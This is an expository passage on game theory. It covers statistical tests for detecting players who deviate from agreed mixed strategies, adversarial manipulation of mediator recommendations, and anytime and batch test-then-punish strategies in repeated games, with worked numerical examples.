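A deviator who expects change detection has to balance the gain per round against the time before an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) analyses this trade-off in a game where a mediator, such as a map service that suggests routes, recommends actions to the players. An adversary secretly changes the distribution of recommendations at some round to harm one player. The victim follows the recommendations, sees only their own payoffs, and tries to detect the change.

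If π(u) is the agreed probability that the victim receives payoff u, the adversary should replace it with a distribution proportional to

π(u) · e^(−θu),

where a larger θ makes low payoffs more likely. Kazari and colleagues prove that, among all manipulations with a given KL divergence from π, this *exponential tilting* reduces the victim's average payoff the most. The victim uses a generalised CUSUM that looks for every tilt above a minimum size. Its delay is approximately ln γ divided by the KL divergence, where γ is the average run length.

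The adversary does the most total harm by using the smallest tilt allowed. For small θ, the harm per round is proportional to θ but the divergence is proportional to θ², so the total harm before detection grows as θ shrinks. In the running example, the formula for an average run length of 10,000 gives about 46 extra heads before detection for a player who uses 0.6/0.4 and about 92 for one who uses 0.55/0.45, because the bias is half as large but detection takes four times as long. Kazari and colleagues therefore require the adversary to cause at least a chosen loss per round. They argue that real games end, so a smaller loss per round cannot add up to much.

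They simulated a version of the game of Chicken with an average payoff of 6.08 and a minimum loss of 0.5 per round. At an average run length of 50,000 rounds, detection took about 500 rounds and the victim lost less than 250 in total. That is small compared with the roughly 300,000 the victim would earn in 50,000 rounds, but it is about 8% of the payoff from a 500-round game. Larger tilts were detected faster and did less total harm. The method also worked in a traffic game with 528 players on the road network of Sioux Falls, where the agreed distribution was only approximately an equilibrium.

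The victim's guarantee covers only exponential tilts. In the simulations, the detector also caught randomly chosen manipulations, but Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knows the detector might do more damage with some other distribution. They also assume the adversary keeps to one distribution after the change.

### Why no test can detect every changing deviation

If every deviator kept to one strategy, a single test would be enough. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives the exact condition under which one test is certain to detect every fixed alternative. There must be a list of events, each concerning a finite number of rounds, such that every alternative makes at least one of them more likely than any null distribution does. For an agreed mixed strategy p, the K single actions form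 such a list, because any other strategy q gives some action a higher probability than p does.

No such test exists once q may change from round to round. Suppose the player uses either 0.6/0.4 or 0.4/0.6 in each round, following a schedule that the observer doesn't know. If the player chose the schedule by tossing a fair coin for each round, the actions would have the same distribution as an honest player's, since ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.5. Any test with a lifetime error of at most α therefore rejects with probability at most α on average over all the schedules. For some schedules, then, the test has at most an α chance of ever rejecting, even though the player deviates by 0.1 in every round. For at least half of all schedules, the chance is at most 2α. Restarting the bets or adding memory only changes which schedules the test is unlikely to detect.

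A deviation can also fade too quickly to detect reliably. Suppose the probability of heads in round t is 0.5 + 0.1/t. The KL divergences of all the rounds add up to only about 0.033, so by Pinsker's inequality any test is at most 13 percentage points more likely to flag this player than an honest one. At α = 0.05, the chance of ever detecting the player is at most 18%, however long the observer watches. The expected number of extra heads still grows without limit, at a logarithmic rate.

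Because of this difficulty, Capitaine and colleagues prove detection only for players who keep to one mixture. Many undetectable deviations are also unprofitable, which makes this restriction less serious. If the payoff from heads always exceeds the payoff from tails by the same amount, a player who favours heads half the time and tails the other half gains nothing on average, apart from the effect of discounting. Switching between the two helps only if it tracks something that affects the payoffs. For example, an inspector who should choose evenly between two sites might favour the nearer one on rainy days and the farther one on dry days. If half the days were rainy, the overall frequencies would be correct, but the inspector would get wet less often. An observer who recorded the weather and kept separate counts for rainy and dry days could detect a 0.6/0.4 bias of this kind in about 330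 rounds.

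## Punishing deviations on statistical evidence in a repeated game

A test deters deviations only if an alarm has consequences. In a repeated game, the players can punish a suspected deviation themselves by ending their cooperation, but they have to decide how much evidence to require before doing so.

### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

The simplest threat is *grim trigger*. Everyone follows the agreed strategies until someone deviates. From then on, everyone plays a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game that leaves each player worse off than the agreement did. Let v be a player's agreed payoff per round, u̲ the payoff during punishment, and ū the highest payoff the player can get in any round. If the others notice every deviation at once, a deviator earns at most ū in one round and u̲ in all later rounds. Deviating does not pay if

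(1 − β) · ū + β · u̲ ≤ v, or equivalently β ≥ (ū − v)/(ū − u̲).

Take a two-player game in which only one player has agreed to mix, choosing heads and tails with probability 0.5 each. While the other player cooperates, heads earns the mixing player 1 on average and tails earns 0.2, so v = 0.6. Let u̲ be 0.2 and ū be 1. The condition is then β ≥ 0.5. Patience is easier to picture as a *horizon* of 1/(1 − β) rounds, the average length of the game if it ended with probability 1 − β after each round. Here a horizon of two rounds is enough.

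The *folk theorem* generalises this result to any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than the punishment, which players can sustain if they are sufficiently patient. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version in which the other players can hold a deviator down to the lowest payoff they can enforce. This version covers all two-player games, and larger games that meet a further condition. Holding a deviator to that payoff often requires mixing. In matching pennies, for example, Odd can hold Even to winning half the time only by tossing a fair coin.

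Their equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, which means that following the strategy remains a best response after every history, including those that should never occur. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

Grim trigger requires that everyone can see a first deviation. If the others see only actions, the player in the example can show heads every time and earn 1 per round, and no single round proves a deviation.

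### Earlier answers to imperfect monitoring

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In Rubinstein (1979), *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, a tax authority finds unreported income but cannot tell evasion from an innocent oversight. Leniency towards accidents encourages people to commit the offence deliberately. If the same taxpayer files every year, the authority can convict only when the share of years with an offence exceeds the accident rate by a margin that shrinks as the record grows. By the law of the iterated logarithm, if the margin shrinks slowly enough, an honest taxpayer will exceed it only finitely often. Finitely many wrongful convictions do not change a long-run average payoff, so they do not matter to taxpayers who care only about that average.

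In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) studied an employer (the principal) who sees an agent's results but not the agent's effort. If both care about long-run averages, they can sustain fully efficient behaviour. If they discount the future, early mistakes matter, but the two can still come as close to full efficiency as they like if they are patient enough. In Radner's *review strategy*, the principal adds up the results over a fixed number of rounds and imposes a penalty phase if the total is too low. Longer reviews lead to fewer mistakes but require more patience, because the agent can shirk until the review ends.

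Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare equilibria in which a principal or mediator keeps such records private with equilibria in which everyone sees and responds to each signal. They find that privacy brings only small gains under a condition that lets the signals distinguish between players' deviations. As the players become more patient, the inefficiency shrinks at the same rate in both cases, measured as a power of one minus the discount factor.

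Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, applied the idea to cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so a low price could mean either that someone has secretly overproduced or that demand is weak. The firms start a temporary price war whenever the price falls below a trigger. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so each price war punishes innocent firms, and every firm knows this. They still have to fight these price wars, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. The same is true of any equilibrium in which players punish on statistical evidence.

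The most general answer is in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994), which proves a folk theorem for games in which everyone sees a signal that depends on the actions but does not fully reveal them. Its central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. This is easy to satisfy when the signal is the list of actions itself, since each player's deviations change the frequencies of that player's own actions.

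Proofs of this kind make future payoffs depend on each signal. In the example, heads earns 0.8 more than tails in the current round. The players can cancel this advantage by arranging that the mixing player's average payoff afterwards is higher by

0.8 · (1 − β)/β

if the action was tails. With β = 0.99 the difference is only 0.008 per round. The player is then indifferent between heads and tails and has no reason to favour either, so nobody needs to test anything. The difficulty is in finding future strategies that deliver exactly the right payoffs after every history. Capitaine and colleagues point out that the general proofs show such strategies exist without constructing them. Their own strategies are simple enough to write down, but they are only approximate equilibria.

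### The anytime test-then-punish strategy

In the first strategy that Capitaine and colleagues propose, everyone plays the agreed mixed strategy and runs the same test on every player after each round. When any test rejects, all players switch permanently to the punishment equilibrium, regardless of whose play triggered the rejection. Nobody can gain by refusing to carry out the punishment, because it is a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

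The test has to meet two conditions:

- If all N players are honest, the probability that the test ever rejects a given player is at most α/N. The chance that honest players are ever punished is then at most α.
- If some player deviates by more than ε in total variation distance, the expected detection time has a finite upper limit that covers all such deviations.

The plug-in e-process meets the first condition with a threshold of N/α. Capitaine and colleagues establish the second condition only for players who play a fixed mixture.

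Under these conditions, their theorem guarantees honest players a payoff between (1 − α)v and v, so false alarms reduce the agreed payoff by at most a fraction α. If the players are also patient enough, no deviation that the second condition covers can raise a player's payoff by more than ε + α, which makes the strategy an *approximate Nash equilibrium*. The tolerance ε + α can be large. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, it is 0.15, a quarter of the agreed payoff in the example.

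To see how much patience the theorem requires, suppose the test catches a deviator after τ rounds. Those rounds make up a share 1 − β^τ of the discounted total, and the deviator earns at most ū in each. The remaining share, β^τ, is worth at most u̲ per round. The deviator's payoff is therefore at most

ū − β^τ · (ū − u̲).

The detection time τ is random, so the deviator's expected payoff depends on the average of β^τ. Because β^τ falls more slowly as τ grows, it is convex, and by Jensen's inequality its average is at least β^E[τ]. For example, if β = 0.99 and the test catches the deviator after either 50 or 250 rounds with equal probability, the average of β^τ is 0.34. If detection always took 150 rounds, it would be 0.22. An uncertain detection time is therefore worse for the deviator than a certain one with the same mean, because early detection lowers the payoff by more than equally late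 detection raises it, so a limit on the mean detection time is sufficient.

Writing τ from here on for the largest expected detection time of any covered deviation, deviating does not pay if ū − β^τ · (ū − u̲) is at most (1 − α)v, which gives the patience condition:

β^τ ≥ (ū − (1 − α)v)/(ū − u̲).

With α = 0 and τ = 1 this is the condition for grim trigger.

### Choosing the significance level

The significance level affects both sides of the condition. Lowering α delays detection, which makes β^τ smaller, while raising it reduces what honest players can expect from cooperating, so they have less to lose. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.75α, and no amount of patience is enough once α exceeds 2/3.

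The next table uses the detection time for an observer who knows that the deviator plays 0.6/0.4, τ = ln(1/α)/0.0201.

| α | Expected detection time | Required β^τ | Required horizon | Guaranteed honest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 0.875 | 258 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 69 | 0.688 | 184 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 149 | 0.538 | 240 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 343 | 0.501 | 497 | 0.599 |

The condition requires the least patience when α is about 0.25. But players should not choose α for that reason, because a quarter of honest partnerships could then end in punishment. The minimum also depends on the theorem's simplifying assumption that the punishment phase is worth nothing to honest players. If we count the 0.2 they would still earn, the required horizon falls steadily as α rises, from 231 rounds at α = 0.05 to 120 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the players need no patience because they start in the punishment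 equilibrium, but this achieves nothing.

A better rule is to choose the lowest false alarm rate α that the players' patience allows. A horizon of 240 rounds permits α = 0.05, and one of about 990 rounds permits α = 10⁻⁶.

This calculation is idealised because real observers do not know q, and the theorem requires the longest expected detection time over all deviations beyond ε. With α = 0.05, the plug-in process takes about 250 rounds to detect the 0.6/0.4 player, which raises the required horizon from 240 to about 400 rounds. The proven limit of 492 rounds for all fixed deviations of at least 0.1 raises the required horizon to about 790. The first term of Capitaine and colleagues' bound alone raises it above 4,800.

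In other ways the calculation is too strict. It assumes the deviator earns 1 in every round before detection, but a player who shows heads 60% of the time earns only 0.68. Using 0.68 reduces the required horizon at α = 0.05 from 240 to about 100 rounds. The bound from Jensen's inequality is also loose. If we keep the payoff of 1 but account for the variation in detection times, the horizon falls to about 200 rounds.

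### Why small deviations earn more before detection

In the example, a deviation of size ε gains 0.8ε per round. As with the adversary in the game with a mediator, smaller deviations gain more in total because they take so much longer to detect. The table shows this for α = 0.05 and an observer who knows q. The last column gives the approximate change in the player's discounted average payoff for a horizon of 240 rounds, including the punishment and allowing for variation in detection times.

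| Probability of heads | Expected detection time | Total gain before detection | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36 | 5.8 | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | 149 | 12 | −0.20 |
| 0.55 | 598 | 24 | −0.05 |
| 0.52 | 3,744 | 60 | +0.014 |
| 0.51 | 15,000 | 120 | +0.008 |
| 0.501 | 1.5 million | 1,200 | +0.0008 |

Without discounting, the player who shows heads with probability 0.501 would do best. But collecting the 1,200 takes over a million rounds, and a player with a horizon of 240 rounds gives almost no weight to most of them. The present value of an extra 0.0008 per round is only about 0.2, however long the game lasts. The most profitable fixed deviation is to show heads about 52% of the time. It is small enough that punishment usually comes too late to matter much, and it raises the average payoff by about 0.014, or a little over 2%.

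More patient players care more about late punishment, so the most profitable deviation becomes smaller and gains less per round. The margin ε can therefore shrink towards zero as β approaches 1.

### Deviations that respond to the test

A player who can see the evidence can change mixtures in response. In the example, the player could show heads until the evidence approaches the threshold, play honestly until it falls, and then start again. The theorem for the anytime strategy does not cover this, and no test is certain to detect it, but the player gains little from it.

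While the other player cooperates, heads is worth 1 on average and tails 0.2, whenever the player chooses them. The total gain therefore depends only on the number of heads, which is exactly what the plug-in process measures. Suppose it has not rejected after n rounds, and let f be the frequencies observed so far. The evidence is below 1/α, but it is also at least 1/(n + 1) times the wealth of the best pot, which is e^(n·KL(f‖p)). Hence

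n · KL(f‖p) < ln(1/α) + ln(n + 1).

By Pinsker's inequality, and because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the total gain over these n rounds is at most

√( n · (ln(1/α) + ln(n + 1)) / 2 ).

For α = 0.05 this is about 20 after 100 rounds and 247 after 10,000, so the gain per round falls from 0.2 to 0.025. For a player with a horizon of H rounds, the same argument limits the gain in average payoff to

√( (ln(1/α) + ln(H + 1)) / (2H) ) + 1/H,

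where 1/H allows for the round in which the test rejects. With H = 10,000 this is again about 0.025.

The player might also gain by avoiding false alarms. A player can ensure that the test never rejects by always choosing the action that is behind in the count. The gain from this is at most α(v − u̲), or 0.02 in the example. So with a horizon of 10,000 rounds, no strategy can earn more than about 0.045 above honest play.

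Capitaine and colleagues list the restriction to fixed mixtures as a weakness of the anytime approach. Guaranteed detection requires this restriction, but by this argument deterrence does not. The exception is when the payoffs vary with something the test ignores, such as the weather in the inspector's case. The overall count then no longer limits the gain, and the observer needs separate counts for each situation.

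### Why an honest past weakens the threat

A more serious problem is that the anytime strategy detects deviations more slowly after a long period of cooperation. A player who always shows heads from the start fails the plug-in test in round 8 at α = 0.05. If the player first shows equal numbers of heads and tails over 1,000 rounds, detection takes about 120 further rounds of only heads. It takes about 390 after 10,000 balanced rounds and about 1,300 after 100,000.

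A player with a horizon of 240 rounds gives a weight of only 0.4% to everything more than 1,300 rounds away. In round 100,000 the player therefore gains by abandoning the agreement, earning almost 1 per round instead of 0.6, so the strategy is not even approximately subgame perfect. The players can't ignore this history as rare, because honest players reach round 100,000 without an alarm at least 95% of the time. The strategy is still an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only because round 100,000 has practically no weight at the start of the game.

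A different test would not solve this. If an honest player's risk of ever being punished is at most α, the risks in successive blocks of 1,000 rounds add up to at most α, so they must shrink towards zero. Any record of 1,000 actions is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely from a player who always shows heads as from an honest one. Because this factor is fixed, the chance of catching the deviator within a block must also shrink towards zero. Late enough in the game, the player can deviate for 1,000 rounds with almost no risk.

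### Testing in batches

Capitaine and colleagues' second strategy has no lifetime limit. The players divide the game into batches of L rounds. At the end of each batch, they compare each player's action frequencies in that batch with the agreed mixture. If the absolute differences add up to δ or more for any player, everyone switches permanently to the punishment equilibrium. Otherwise, they reset the counts and start the next batch.

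This closely resembles Radner's review strategy, although Radner's penalty phases are temporary. Capitaine and colleagues say their study is the first to use hypothesis testing to analyse repeated games with imperfect public monitoring. That seems right for anytime-valid tests, but Radner's reviews already work like fixed-sample tests.

The batch strategy covers every kind of deviation, because a player who passes the test can have gained only a little, whatever the pattern of play. Capitaine and colleagues show that the gain per round within a batch is at most

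δ + 3 · (1 − β^L).

The first term allows for frequencies that are slightly off, within the tolerance. The second comes mostly from the order of the actions. A player can show all the heads first and all the tails later, which leaves the frequencies unchanged but brings the better payoffs forward. This matters little if a batch is short compared with the players' horizon.

A deviator no longer benefits from a long honest past, because the record before the current batch doesn't affect later tests. The strategy is therefore approximately subgame perfect, except after unusual histories, which have a small probability. For instance, an honest player who has been very unlucky may know halfway through a batch that they will almost certainly fail the test, and would then do better to show heads for the rest of the batch.

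To limit both the gain from deviating and the probability of an unusual history to ε, Capitaine and colleagues set δ = ε/16 and

L = (258K²/ε²) · ln(126KN/ε²),

rounded up. For two players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, this is 103,200 · ln(50,400), or about 1.1 million rounds. Their result also requires β^L to be between 1 − ε/16 and 1 − ε/32, so the players' horizon must be between about 180 million and 360 million rounds. Part of this is slack in the proof. If both players should use 0.5/0.5, a more exact calculation of the false alarm rate would allow batches of about 400,000 rounds with the same tolerance. The batches would still be long, because the test must notice a shift of about 0.3 percentage points in the share of heads.

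Players can be too patient, because honest players are certain to be punished eventually. Each new batch carries the same positive chance of a false alarm, so one is sure to occur in an endless game. Players with a moderate horizon discount the resulting punishment heavily, but more patient players give it more weight. They can compensate by choosing longer batches.

In practice the wait for a false alarm may be very long. With batches of 1.1 million rounds and two honest players who are supposed to mix 0.5/0.5, the probability of a false alarm is roughly one in ten billion per batch. An anytime test with α = 0.05 is far more likely to lead to honest players being punished within any realistic period, even though its lifetime guarantee is better.

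### Comparing the two strategies

The table compares the two strategies for a game with the same payoffs as before, in which both players should play each of their two actions with probability 0.5. With either strategy, a player can gain at most 0.1 by deviating. For the anytime strategy, this means ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, and the horizon comes from the explicit bound on the plug-in process's detection time.

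| | Anytime | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that honest players are ever punished | at most 5% | 100% |
| Guaranteed honest payoff | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Required horizon | about 3,900 rounds | 180 to 360 million rounds |
| Deviations covered by the published theorem | fixed mixtures | all |
| Still an approximate equilibrium late in the game | no | yes, after likely histories |

The batch strategy gives a stronger equilibrium, but few interactions last long enough to use it with these constants. An inspector who makes one visit a day would need about 3,000 years to complete one batch. The anytime strategy is better suited to games of a few thousand rounds, which end before the players' record is long enough to make the threat of punishment worthless. Capitaine and colleagues also recommend it where fairness matters or players are averse to risk, because most honest partnerships are never punished.

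The players can also keep the lifetime limit and delay the loss of deterrence by using an e-process that starts a new bet every round. Its detection time grows only logarithmically with the length of the honest period. If the observer bets on 0.6/0.4 at α = 0.05, with the weights described earlier and a horizon of 2,000 rounds, the patience condition for that deviation holds for roughly the first seven million rounds.
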